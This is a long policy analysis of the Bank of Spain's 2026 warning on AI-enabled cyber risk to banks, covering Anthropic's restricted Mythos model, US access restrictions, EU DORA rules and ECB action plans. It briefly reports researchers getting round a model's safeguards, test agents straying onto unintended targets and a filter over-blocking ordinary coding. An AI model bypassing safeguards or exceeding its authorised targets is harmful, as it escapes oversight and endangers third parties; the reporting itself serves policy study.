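Two months after the Bank of Spain's report, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the EU financial system as a whole, used stronger language. It considers the development of advanced AI models with cyber skills a source of systemic risks to that system, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The Bank had warned against alarm and said there was no evidence of an immediate systemic threat. Both can be right, since a source of risk can exist for years before it becomes an immediate threat.

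The ESRB reasons much as the Bank of Spain does. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) has sections on common exposures and the "collapse of defensive time buffers", which correspond to the Bank's points about shared technology and faster exploitation of vulnerabilities.

In *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, published by the ECB in November, Gardó, Klaus, Pistorius and Wendelborn (2026) agree with the Bank that dependence on shared technology providers could turn an incident outside banking into a wider financial disruption. They name three ways for an attack to spread: interrupted operations, financial links between institutions and lost confidence. Their account is similar to the Bank's fast route.

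The Bank of Spain called the balance between attack and defence uncertain. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reports the ECB's view that defenders could be at a disadvantage, at least in the near term. Attackers can use cheap AI agents, while banks have to pay for the most advanced models and follow rules on how they use them, and regulation slows their decisions. The argument about cost is plausible but incomplete, because banks can use cheap models too, and an attacker may need an expensive one to break into a well-defended bank.

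The ECB also had evidence that other models would catch up with Mythos, which the Bank could only assume. Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cyber security tests within four months of its release, though only the most advanced models could manage the harder tests. This agrees with what the AI Security Institute found about open models in the summer.

The ECB's figures on actual attacks are weaker evidence. They come from a database of publicly reported incidents that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. The database leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out for money, and its inclusion rules became broader in February 2023, which may explain part of the later increase. The data therefore cannot show that AI has caused more attacks on banks.

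The ECB did not predict a crisis either. In the review that contains the analysis, it described banks as "strongly positioned to absorb shocks" because they have ample liquidity, spare capital and healthy profits. These strengths matter most for the later links, when depositors leave or borrowers default, but they would not restore a disabled computer system.

### The Funcas scenarios

Rodríguez Fernández had gone further than either central bank in his June paper for Funcas, which describes five stages by which a cyber attack could spread through the financial system. First, an attacker finds a way to exploit software that banks depend on. The attack then disrupts their systems or payments. Some banks fail to meet obligations to one another, and others start hoarding cash. The news spreads and depositors react. Finally, banks and investors sell similar assets at the same time, and markets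 fall.

He illustrates each stage with real examples. For the first two he uses the flaws that Mythos found, the attack on ICBC and the CrowdStrike outage. For the other three he uses the run on Silicon Valley Bank, a sudden fall in Japanese and other share prices in August 2024, and the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated selling helped drive American shares down by about 9% in 36 minutes. None of these last three events began with a cyber attack. Each stage has happened, but no known event has gone through all five.

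The paper also contains four scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a global bank | AI-driven attack on the bank and three of its main suppliers, with 8 to 24 hours of disruption | Direct losses of $1 billion to $2 billion or more |
| Deposit run | Fake videos and posts about a bank with $200 billion in assets | 25% to 40% of deposits leave in 12 hours |
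| Market crash | Trading programs react together to false news | Shares fall 10% to 12% in a day |
| Provider outage | A major AI or cloud company fails for 12 to 48 hours | Several global banks suffer disruption at once |

The author considers these figures plausible but gives no probabilities. He calls the scenarios calibrated, but this mainly means he took numbers from past events and adjusted them by judgement. For example, Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in a day, and he assumes an AI-driven run would be at least as large and take half the time. Yet about 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with 60% at the imaginary bank. Insured customers have less reason to run, so the estimate may well be too high.

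Only the attack on a global bank and the provider outage bear directly on the Bank of Spain's warning. The deposit run and the market crash start with false information and do not require anyone to find a software flaw. They are real dangers of AI, but slower patching would not make them worse, and access to Mythos would do little to prevent them. The attack on a global bank is closest to what the Bank of Spain describes. It causes a large loss and several days of disruption, well short of a systemic crisis. The provider outage best fits the Bank of Spain's concern about shared suppliers, though the cause might be a faulty update rather than an attack.

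Rodríguez Fernández argues that an attack on one or two of Spain's three largest banks could plausibly become systemic, because the three hold about 72% of the Spanish market, by the World Bank figure he cites. The Bank of Spain's condition refers to attacks on multiple banks, but in such a concentrated system two might be enough. Problems could also come from abroad, since Santander earned 17.4% of its 2024 revenue in Spain, less than the 21.6% it earned in Brazil.

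Large banks also have advantages. They coped better with the attack on the American technology provider, and being hacked slowed deposit growth only at small banks. An attack is therefore probably less likely to disable a large Spanish bank than a small one, but it would do far more damage if it did. Even if the average loss is the same in both cases, a financial stability authority has good reason to worry more about the large bank.

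## The calls for access to defensive AI and for international cooperation

A large bank can spend heavily on security and still depend on software it did not write and cannot inspect. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and the US government decided who could use Claude Mythos, one of the strongest tools for finding and exploiting flaws in such software. Banco de España called it "necessary" for firms outside the United States to have access to Project Glasswing or something similar, and it wanted countries to test new technologies together and share the findings. Anthropic partly met these requests by extending Glasswing to more than 15 countries and agreeing to brief the Financial Stability Board. But in June the US government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models overnight, and large British banks were still waiting for access to Mythos in July.

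### The case for access

The Bank reasons that attacks can cross borders because firms all over the world use the same software and do business with each other. Glasswing gives its members a head start in preparing their defences, but the Bank described them as a small group of US firms. Other firms stay exposed for longer. An attack that begins with them could spread to everyone else, including the members, so if this is right, wider access is in America's interest too.

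Most of this holds up. All eleven launch partners that Anthropic named have their headquarters in the United States, though the company did not name the 40 or so other organisations that also had access. The partners also had a real head start. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first 50 or so found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in under two months. Some of those ratings may be too high, as Claude's have tended to be, but even half that number would be a lot. And when attackers hit the American technology provider that Kotidis and Schreft studied, payment problems spread to banks that had never used it.

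Not every bank necessarily needs the model itself. Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation were in Glasswing from the first day, and when they fix a flaw, a bank in Madrid can install the same patch as JPMorganChase. A bank needs its own access mainly to check things nobody else will, such as its payment programs, its mobile app and the connections between its old and new systems. A flaw in one of these usually endangers only that bank. The Bank of Spain was most worried about technology that many firms share, and for that technology, the maintainers need Mythos most.

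This points to a narrower request than the one the Bank made. European companies that sell software to many banks, or that run payment systems, have a stronger claim to early access than a typical bank. Spain's three largest banks are an exception, because an attack on any one of them would matter to the whole system. Anthropic seems to have reasoned similarly when it chose new members in June. It wrote that many of them maintain code that many other organisations rely on, and that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

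### Who got in and who was cut off

In April, before the Bank of Spain asked for access to Mythos, European banks already had reason to expect it. On 16 April, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, promised British financial institutions access "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). On 21 April, sources quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) expected banks in the rest of Europe to get it within days or weeks. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) reported on 24 April that JPMorganChase was the only bank whose access Anthropic had publicly confirmed, though Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup reportedly had it too.

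None of this had happened by 13 May, when Frank Elderson of the ECB confirmed that euro-area banks did not have the model. The reason seems to have been political. Rodríguez Fernández, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that Anthropic agreed, at the White House's request, not to distribute Mythos more widely. According to Payment Expert (2026), the US government feared that powerful cyber capabilities would fall into the wrong hands or spread too widely overseas. Box 5.3 does not mention the White House. The Bank wrote as if access depended on how Anthropic designed its programme, though the White House may have been harder to persuade than the company.

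Anthropic made the first big expansion of the programme on 2 June, 19 days after the Bank's report, inviting about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The expansion would bring the total to about 200 organisations, and the new members reportedly included Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026). There is no sign that the Bank of Spain influenced the decision, and Anthropic had been planning to widen the programme since April.

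Anthropic singled out power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, industries with few members in the first group, and banks were not the main beneficiaries. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Fifth Third, an American regional bank, received an invitation a week later. So American banks much smaller than JPMorganChase were joining while much larger European ones waited.

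Anthropic released Fable 5, the public model, and Mythos 5, the restricted one, on 9 June. Three days later, the US government intervened again and ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

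The government cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around the model's safeguards and made it identify some software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit in the report. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a great deal to lose in the dispute. If that account is right, the government took away a defensive tool over a weakness that gave attackers almost nothing new.

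*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users of the older Mythos Preview kept their access after the order, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. US organisations were also the first to regain access, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of them on 26 June. Fortune (2026) noted the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had had to do to satisfy officials.

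The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for its international partners. By mid-July Anthropic had started to supply organisations outside the United States. Seers reported for Reuters, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, that the large British banks were not among them and had no date for access. Pip White had promised access within a week three months earlier. The few banks in Britain that had Mythos were mostly the local operations of American lenders.

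AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA had eventually gained access to Mythos 5, after negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic, and was testing it. A search found no report of any Spanish bank receiving Mythos, but one may have received it without any announcement, since Anthropic did not name the 150 organisations it invited in June.

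### Leaks and misuse

Every new member could let the wrong person use the model. If each had a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one did would be about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. Even a programme whose members are all careful becomes risky if it has enough of them.

A leak of access to Mythos would be much less serious than the theft of the model itself. Glasswing's members do not hold a copy of Mythos. They use it through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so a thief would get an account that Anthropic could close. The thief could still do harm, because Mythos can build some exploits within two hours, and the thief would keep them after the account was closed.

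This is a good argument for vetting members and adding them gradually, but a much weaker one for leaving out European banks in particular. The ECB already examines the security of large Spanish banks, and it is hard to see why they would be a greater risk than American regional banks. The US government may know of risks it has not made public, but the fear that the model would spread "overseas" is about where users are, which is weak evidence of how careful they are.

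The case for restricting access to Mythos has also weakened since April, when Mythos was furthest ahead of other models. Anthropic forecast that many other companies would soon have models of the same class, and that some might release theirs without safeguards. Once criminals have a comparable model, keeping Mythos from a bank protects nobody and leaves the bank with flaws it could have fixed.

### Finding flaws without being able to fix them

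A bank that already struggles to install patches might get little from a tool that finds more flaws for it to fix. Anthropic itself calls the checking, disclosing and patching of flaws the bottleneck in cyber security, and the slow pace of patching on its disclosure dashboard supports that. It plans to move its support for partners from finding flaws towards fixing them.

But a bank has more control over its own software than over the open-source programs on that dashboard, many of which depend on a few volunteers. It decides what its programmers work on and does not have to persuade anyone else to accept a repair. It can also use the model before a program goes live, and a flaw caught then never needs an urgent patch on a running payment system. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos for such checks and to write patches.

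Old code is the hardest to repair, and an attacker with a similar model would probably look there first. According to Anthropic, Mythos can help rewrite old programs in languages that prevent memory errors, but this would take a long time. In the meantime, a bank that knows about a flaw it cannot yet repair can isolate the system or monitor it more closely. However, the bank would then have a list of its own weak points, which would be useful to an attacker who obtained it.

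I expect access to Mythos would help large banks far more than small ones. A small bank often buys most of its software and has few people who could act on what the model found. Giving the model to the bank's suppliers would help the bank more and also protect the suppliers' other customers.

### Dependence on American suppliers

The worry about relying on a foreign supplier was theoretical until the June suspension. Rodríguez Fernández had already argued that reliance on a few AI and cloud companies was becoming a threat to financial stability. He cites a Bank of England finding that the three largest providers supply 44% of the outside AI models used by British financial firms, up from 18% in 2022. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 64% of the world's cloud market. Spanish banks have the same small group of suppliers to choose from, though the British figures may not describe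 Spain well.

The harm to a bank from losing access to a model depends on how it was using the model. If it had spent May searching its payment software with Mythos and repairing what it found, the repairs would still have been in place on 13 June. If it had relied on the model to read its security alarms every night, it would have had a serious gap in its monitoring for at least 18 days, possibly during an attack. Dependence is therefore a strong reason not to build daily defences around a single model that a foreign government can withdraw, though it is little reason to refuse a one-off search.

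FGCSIC, a foundation of Spain's national research council, and Banco Santander, Spain's largest bank, draw a similar lesson in *La nueva frontera europea de la IA B2B*, which treats the suspension as a case study. The report recommends combining outside providers, models that a bank can run in its own controlled environment, staff who can evaluate them, and a plan for losing any of them. It also recommends deciding in advance which processes may depend on an outside service. The advice is sensible, but FGCSIC oversimplifies the suspension. It writes that Anthropic restored both models to the affected users within days, but Mythos users outside the United States had to wait longer.

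A second American supplier would protect a bank against a failure at Anthropic, but not against US government restrictions. *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to 16 Countries* (Liyanage, 2026) reported that OpenAI had launched its own cyber security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for testing. Payment Expert contrasted Anthropic's closed group with OpenAI, which it said allowed hands-on experimentation. This is the kind of "similar" programme the Bank of Spain had in mind. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

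A Spanish bank therefore had several options in the second half of 2026, all of them flawed.

| Option | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos through Glasswing | Very strong at building exploits | By invitation only, and the US government can suspend it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone can buy it | Its safeguards block much security work, and the June order covered it too |
| OpenAI's restricted models | A second supplier | Under the same government |
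| Chinese open-weight models | The bank can run them itself, so nobody can switch them off | Weaker at hard exploits, and supervisors are asking about them |
| A European model | Under European law | None has shown abilities like those of Mythos |

Fable 5 is a worse substitute than it looks. To end the suspension, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the company admits that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The filter may therefore hinder bank security teams, whose daily work resembles an attack.

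Chinese open models would solve the problem of a sudden cut-off. Harriet Rees, a British bank executive who advises the UK finance ministry on AI, suggested in July that Britain should build relationships with AI companies in China and France. But Constantin (2026), in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*, relays a Reuters report from October that US and European banking supervisors were questioning banks about Chinese-built models. This questioning does not amount to a ban, but a bank that used such a model to search its payment systems for vulnerabilities would have to explain that choice to its supervisors.

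### Building European capability

Banco de España had anticipated the dependence problem. Alongside its request for access, it wrote that Europe should develop "robust capabilities" of its own, strengthen its cyber defences and help to design global solutions. It also wanted to keep Europe from falling further behind other regions. These aims are compatible in principle, since Europe could use the American tool now while building an alternative for later.

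FGCSIC puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $19.4 billion in Europe. It concludes that Europe should concentrate on smaller, specialised models for regulated industries rather than try to match the American scale. That may be good advice for processing loan documents, but it is less promising for cyber defence, because Mythos's skill at attacking software came with its general ability, which is strongest in the largest models. A small model might still be useful for narrow jobs such as checking one bank's code for known types of error.

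A European rival to Mythos that arrived in 2029 could reduce dependence, but it would come too late for the preparation that the Bank wanted to start at once. The Bank expected AI to take only one to three more years to develop as a cyber threat, and Rees told Reuters that Britain does not have two years.

Europe could build the capacity to test other developers' models much sooner. The UK's AI Security Institute produced the best independent evidence of what Mythos could do to a network, and ENISA's tests could give the EU comparable evidence. European expertise makes access more useful, but a testing body still needs the developer to grant access and the developer's government not to object. ENISA learned in June how quickly that can change.

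### What the Financial Stability Board can do

The Bank's second request was for international coordination, and the only forum it named was the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The major economies set up the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from countries such as the United States, China and Spain. The FSB recommends policies and presses its members to apply them consistently, but its recommendations are not legally binding. It cannot order a bank to install a patch, require a company to share a model, or overrule an American export order.

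The Bank of Spain still had good reasons to name the FSB. It already takes part in the FSB, so it did not have to create a new forum. According to Rodríguez Fernández, the FSB had in 2024 identified cyber risk and dependence on outside providers as two of four ways in which AI could make the financial system more fragile. The FSB's chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, had also warned on 14 April that Mythos could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". The Bank of Spain claimed only that the FSB could serve as "one of the forums", which suits a body made up of financial officials rather than software testers.

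The Bank's call for international cooperation was more ambitious. It wanted joint testing, with findings shared in a way that avoids "asymmetries". An asymmetry would arise if, say, American supervisors knew that a program used by banks everywhere had a serious flaw and Spanish supervisors did not. Spanish banks would then keep running the program while their American competitors took precautions.

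Full equality would be dangerous, however. The PHP leak showed how hard such secrets are to keep, and telling dozens of governments about every unpatched flaw would multiply that risk. Some of those governments also run hacking operations of their own. A workable arrangement would probably limit the technical details to whoever can repair the flaw and give supervisors less sensitive information, such as which kinds of system need attention first and how well a new model performs in tests. That would remove the asymmetries that matter most to supervisors without giving them exploits.

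### The briefing and what came after

Four days after the Bank of Spain published its report, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had agreed to brief the FSB on weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found in the global financial system. Rodríguez Fernández writes that Bailey had asked for the briefing, and calls it the first time that global financial regulators had treated a leading AI developer as important to the whole system. The Spanish report probably had little to do with the briefing, since Bailey had been speaking publicly about Mythos for a month. But the two events show central bankers adopting the same idea at about the same time.

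A briefing is much less than the Bank had asked for, because the developer chooses what to tell and the listeners cannot check it without using the model themselves. The Bank had made much the same complaint about Anthropic's announcements in May. The briefing could give supervisors outside the United States the same information at the same time as their American counterparts, but it could not give them an independent test.

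Rodríguez Fernández wanted to make the improvised arrangement permanent. In June he urged the FSB to use a planned consultation on sound practices to establish three principles. Authorities would designate the most important AI providers as critical, independent public institutes would test any leading model before its developer offered it to systemically important banks, and developers would follow an agreed procedure for disclosing flaws that AI finds in financial systems. The testing requirement is closest to the Bank of Spain's request. It would also be the hardest to get, because the FSB can only recommend it and the country where most such developers are based would have to agree.

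To settle the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government early access to important new models before release, staff to help officials test them, and advance copies of its reports on threats. It also agreed to take part in a federal clearing house for software vulnerabilities that a presidential order of 2 June had created. The Bank of Spain wanted this sort of testing and information-sharing, but under these arrangements the US government gets it first. The arrangements might become a template for global coordination, as Anthropic hopes, but for now they widen the gap in knowledge that the Bank wanted to avoid.

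Other countries are not entirely shut out, since Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But Bailey evidently did not think the briefing had solved the problem. In a speech on 14 July he again called on the United States to cooperate more and argued that "no country can seal itself off" from systems that cross borders, Seers reported.

Central banks and supervisors asked for different things in these months. Bailey appealed to the US government. The Bank of Spain had the most complete list, asking for faster repairs, global testing, European technology and access for firms. The ECB concentrated on what banks could do without Mythos, and only its demand was one that banks could not ignore. In July it told the largest banks to draw up a plan by the end of October, as Europa Press reported in *El BCE exige a la banca un plan frente a los riesgos*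 (2026). Authorities in Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had also made public statements about the threat or called in the heads of banks by mid-May, according to Rodríguez Fernández.

### The agreement with Portugal

The clearest example of cross-border cooperation involving the Bank of Spain is a smaller agreement with the Bank of Portugal. The two banks' leaders signed a memorandum of understanding at their third joint meeting of the year, held in Lisbon on 22 and 23 October. *Banco de Portugal e Banco de Espanha lançam cooperação para acelerar transição* (Alves, 2026) describes a programme on post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The programme may have three phases. The banks would first exchange information and methods, then study which suppliers and systems their financial sectors share and how ready they are, and finally run tests.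 They might also set up a working group with the industry for the second and third phases.

At the same meeting, but as a separate item, the two central banks discussed AI's risks and opportunities with the heads of some of the largest financial institutions in both countries. The agreement itself is not about Mythos or similar models. A later report by the Portuguese broadcaster RTP, *Banco de Portugal e Espanha trabalham em conjunto para reforçar segurança digital* (2026), describes the cooperation more broadly, as an agreement to protect customers' money and data from cyber attacks.

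The two banks could agree on this and not on AI access probably because new encryption methods are public, so nobody needs permission from an American company or its government to prepare for them. The work could still help with the AI problem. If the second phase produces a list of the suppliers that Spanish and Portuguese banks share, the list will also show whose software to search for flaws first.

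The Bank of Spain mentioned the Portuguese cooperation again in its next Financial Stability Report, on 3 December. Aguado (2026) reports in *Spain, Portugal eye quantum-proof encryption to protect payments* that the Bank warned that AI and quantum computing could both disrupt payments. It now wanted central banks to use their regulatory and supervisory powers to identify and reduce such systemic risks. It also said that AI risks would need close monitoring in the coming quarters. Aguado's article does not mention Glasswing or the request for access, which had led his story in May.

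## Whether banks' defences and European rules are sufficient

Banco de España called Europe's existing regulatory and supervisory frameworks for banks' technology, which predate Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, "conceptually sound" and said they already contained the core controls. It did not ask for new rules, but it wrote that the frameworks' designers had made different assumptions about the speed, automation and scale of attackers. It therefore said supervisors should update those assumptions, along with their scenarios and practices.

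Both statements can be true, because a rule that tells banks to repair flaws promptly stays sound even if "promptly" comes to mean within a day instead of within a month. It is harder to say whether the rules make a bank speed up when attackers do. DORA, the EU's main law on the subject, lets supervisors demand more speed without a change in the law, but some of its fixed intervals are already too long, and most large banks had unresolved weaknesses even by the old standards.

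### What DORA requires

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies in the EU. It has five main parts.

The first is technology-risk management, for which a bank's board has final responsibility. The bank must keep an inventory of its systems, protect them, watch for intruders, and maintain and test plans for restoring services from backups. Detailed rules under DORA also require it to scan the systems behind critical functions for known flaws at least once a week, track the open-source libraries those systems use and set deadlines for installing patches.

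Faster exploitation puts serious strain on the rules for scanning and patching. If attackers have an exploit two days after a flaw becomes public, and the news is equally likely to come on any day between two weekly scans, the next scan will be too late in five cases out of seven. A bank can also learn of a flaw from its suppliers or the news. The patching deadline is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the rules do not specify how many days a bank may allow itself. A bank could always meet a 30-day deadline and still be exposed for 28 days.

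The second part is incident reporting. A bank must notify the authorities of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within another 72 hours and a final one within a month after that. This is quick by administrative standards but slow for an attack on shared software. Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell resumed about 11 hours after the leak, so a bank attacked at that point could have reported on time without giving other banks any useful warning. DORA allows banks to share information about threats with each other but does not require it. Still, a supervisor who gets similar reports from five banks in one afternoon will know that the banks have a common problem.

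The third part, testing, is under the most strain. Banks must test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year, and the most important banks must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, usually every three years.

The fourth part, on suppliers, requires banks to keep a register of their contracts for technology services, write certain rights into them, such as help during an incident, and plan how they would leave a supplier they depend on. This gives a bank some leverage, but a supplier has no duty to patch faster unless the contract says so. Much open-source software has no such supplier, so a bank can track a library that volunteers maintain but has no contract under which to demand a fix.

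Finally, DORA provides for direct oversight of suppliers so widely used that their failure could endanger the financial system. The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the EU's three regulators for banking, insurance and securities markets, lead this oversight, although Box 5.3 attributes it to the ECB. In November 2025 the ESAs designated 19 providers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, published on 31 July 2026, reports that the ESAs had asked relevant providers how they were handling the new threats, and that examinations in 2027 should assess how well prepared those providers are. This part of DORA best fits the Bank's worry about shared suppliers, but it is also among the slowest parts of the regulation.

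In the same statement, the ESAs largely agreed with the Bank of Spain. They called DORA and the EU's AI Act a "solid foundation", but warned in an annex that periodic patching, periodic scanning and annual penetration tests may no longer be enough. They suggested continuous scanning and automated patching of high-risk systems, with clear rules on which patches to automate and a way to undo faulty ones. They also wanted banks to extend automated patching to backup systems, which is sensible because a backup with the same flaw as the original may be vulnerable to the same attack.

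The ESAs drafted much of DORA's technical detail themselves, so this agreement does not independently confirm that the rules are sound. The annex also creates no new requirements, so a bank that keeps scanning weekly still complies with the law, and only pressure from its supervisor will make it do more.

The ESAs stressed that banks should respond in proportion to their size and risk. That is reasonable for spending, because a savings bank cannot afford the same security centre as Santander. But an attacker with an exploit for a common program can use it just as easily against the savings bank, so a supervisor who lets that bank patch more slowly also accepts that it will stay exposed for longer.

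ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out that DORA also gives European banks no right of access to a foreign company's offensive AI tool. Supervisors cannot create that right by interpreting the regulation. DORA can require a bank to find flaws in its systems, but the bank has to use whatever tools it can get.

### Threat-led penetration testing

In an ordinary security test, a bank checks a system for flaws. In threat-led penetration testing, it hires people to attack it as real criminals or spies would, and finds out whether its staff notice. A test under DORA has four main steps:

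1. The bank and the authority agree which critical functions to test, such as payments. Only a small team inside the bank knows about the plan.
2. Threat-intelligence specialists study which groups might attack this particular bank, and how, and write scenarios based on them.
3. The testers, known as the red team, attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The bank's defenders do not know it is a test.
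4. Afterwards both sides go through what they did and saw, and the bank draws up a plan for repairing the weaknesses.

The FSB's *Peer Review of Spain* (2025) calls Spain an early adopter of TIBER, the European framework for such tests, which DORA's version closely follows.

Banco de España wanted testers to be able to imitate the most sophisticated attacks, including those that use models such as Mythos. A test only shows how a bank would fare against the kind of attacker the testers can imitate. A human team might need two weeks to combine several minor flaws into a route to the payment system, which gives the defenders time to notice something odd. If a model could do it in an afternoon, a bank that had caught the human team might well miss the model's attack.

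The advice is right but hard to follow. European testers face the same obstacles as European banks in obtaining Mythos, and the safeguards on the public model, Fable 5, block much of the work a red team does. Running an autonomous model against a bank's live systems is also risky, because it may stray onto other targets, as the AI Security Institute's agents did, or cause a payment outage. A bank could let the model search a copy of its systems and have people carry out the resulting attack on the live ones, though the attack would lose some of the speed the test is meant to measure.

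Testers can already use open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which may make for more realistic tests because any criminal can get them too. But Kimi K3 is weaker than Mythos at difficult exploits, so a bank that withstands attacks using it might not withstand attacks using a better model.

The three-year interval between tests may be a bigger problem than the testers' tools. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, it would grow about 200-fold in three years. A bank that passed in March 2026, just before Anthropic announced Mythos, might not need another test until 2029. Authorities can ask for more frequent tests, but each one takes months of preparation, so smaller exercises between them are probably more practical.

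Most of these tests also cover one bank at a time, whereas the Bank of Spain was most worried about attacks on many at once. DORA allows financial firms to run a pooled test of a supplier they share, which would reflect the systemic danger better than separate tests of each bank.

### The Bank's advice to banks

Banco de España had four main pieces of practical advice for banks. None is new, and their value against a fast attack varies.

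| Advice | What it does against a fast attack | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Better quality control of new software, together with suppliers | Removes flaws before attackers can reach them | Does nothing for old software already in use |
| Faster remediation | Shortens the exposure window after a flaw becomes public | Cannot help before a patch exists |
| Better monitoring of networks, access rights and permissions | Can reveal an intruder who used an unknown flaw | Staff must react before the attacker has finished |
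| More segmentation, meaning barriers between parts of a system | Keeps a break-in from spreading and gains time | Weaker against an attacker who is good at chaining exploits |

In its closing sentence, the Bank of Spain puts most weight on the speed of detection, remediation and coordination, then mentions governance and anticipation. Segmentation appears only in a figure but deserves more attention, because it can limit the spread of an attack even when a bank is too slow to detect it or fix the vulnerability.

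Suppose an intruder must cross four internal barriers to reach the payment system and has a 50% chance of crossing each one unnoticed. If the chances are independent, the intruder gets through about 6% of the time. If better tools raise the chance at each barrier to 80%, the intruder gets through about 41% of the time. The barriers still stop most attacks, but they protect the bank much less. The bank could restore some of the protection by adding barriers or, if its monitoring is good enough, by reacting sooner at each one.

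The four measures also rely on the same staff. Engineers installing emergency patches cannot redesign the network at the same time, and the redesign is usually postponed. A bank that judged itself only by how fast it patched could therefore neglect the redesign, which would protect it best from an unknown flaw.

### From Elderson's warning to the action plans

Frank Elderson was much less cautious in his interview with the ECB's newsletter on 13 May than the Bank of Spain was in the report it published the next day. He called Mythos "a game-changer in cybersecurity", based on the ECB's understanding at the time, and described its ability to find, exploit and combine flaws as established. He also warned of a danger that Box 5.3 does not mention: Mythos could work backwards from a patch to an exploit in hours rather than weeks, which would leave banks that are slow to install patches open to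 attack.

Elderson concluded that banks must fix even minor vulnerabilities right away rather than in a later round of patching. The logic is good, since attackers can combine minor flaws into a serious attack. But a bank's staff cannot fix every flaw at once, and treating them all as urgent gives the bank no way to decide which to fix first.

The ECB then gave more practical guidance in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter of 7 July from the chair of its Supervisory Board to the heads of the significant banks. Buch told them to start with systems exposed to the internet and the technology that guards the edge of their networks. They could then move on to cloud and internal systems, especially critical ones. The attacks on firewalls in October support this order.

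Buch asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October, with measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines. The most urgent tasks were to patch faster on a large scale, detect intruders better and check suppliers. Over the longer term, banks were to replace outdated systems or protect them with extra controls, divide their networks more finely and practise recovering from attacks. In line with the Bank of Spain's call for updated assumptions, Buch's letter included suggestions for exercises in which attacks come very quickly and in great numbers, or gain widespread access through zero-day vulnerabilities.

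Much of the remaining work was not new. Buch told banks to deal without delay with weaknesses that supervisors had already found, including in a 2024 exercise on how banks would recover from a successful cyber attack. According to ActuIA, Elderson had similarly told the *Financial Times* that the issues supervisors had raised with banks for years were still valid but needed faster attention. This is consistent with the Bank's claim that the framework was sound, but it also shows that banks operating under it had left known weaknesses unfixed.

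To save banks time, the ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider delaying other work case by case. This was sensible, because the people who answer supervisors' questions about patching are often the people who organise it. But it meant that supervisors would have less up-to-date information during a dangerous period.

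The plans were due 207 days after Anthropic's announcement. PHP2Shell arrived 11 days before the deadline, so the first big test came while some banks were probably still writing their plans. Buch had also told banks to take immediate measures, and those that did may have been better prepared than progress on their plans suggested.

On 9 November the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers, stated that supervisors were assessing the plans and would share good practices with the industry, but it gave no results. Banks' dealings with their supervisors are normally confidential, so outsiders will probably see only general conclusions, mainly about what banks intend to do. To know whether the plans worked, supervisors will have to measure how quickly banks install the next urgent patch.

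The letter went only to the significant banks. The ESAs left other authorities to set similar expectations for the firms they supervise. In Spain, those firms include the smaller banks that the Bank of Spain supervises directly. Germany's regulator, BaFin, had already issued warnings and assigned more staff and money to cyber supervision, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats*.

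### How well prepared the banks were

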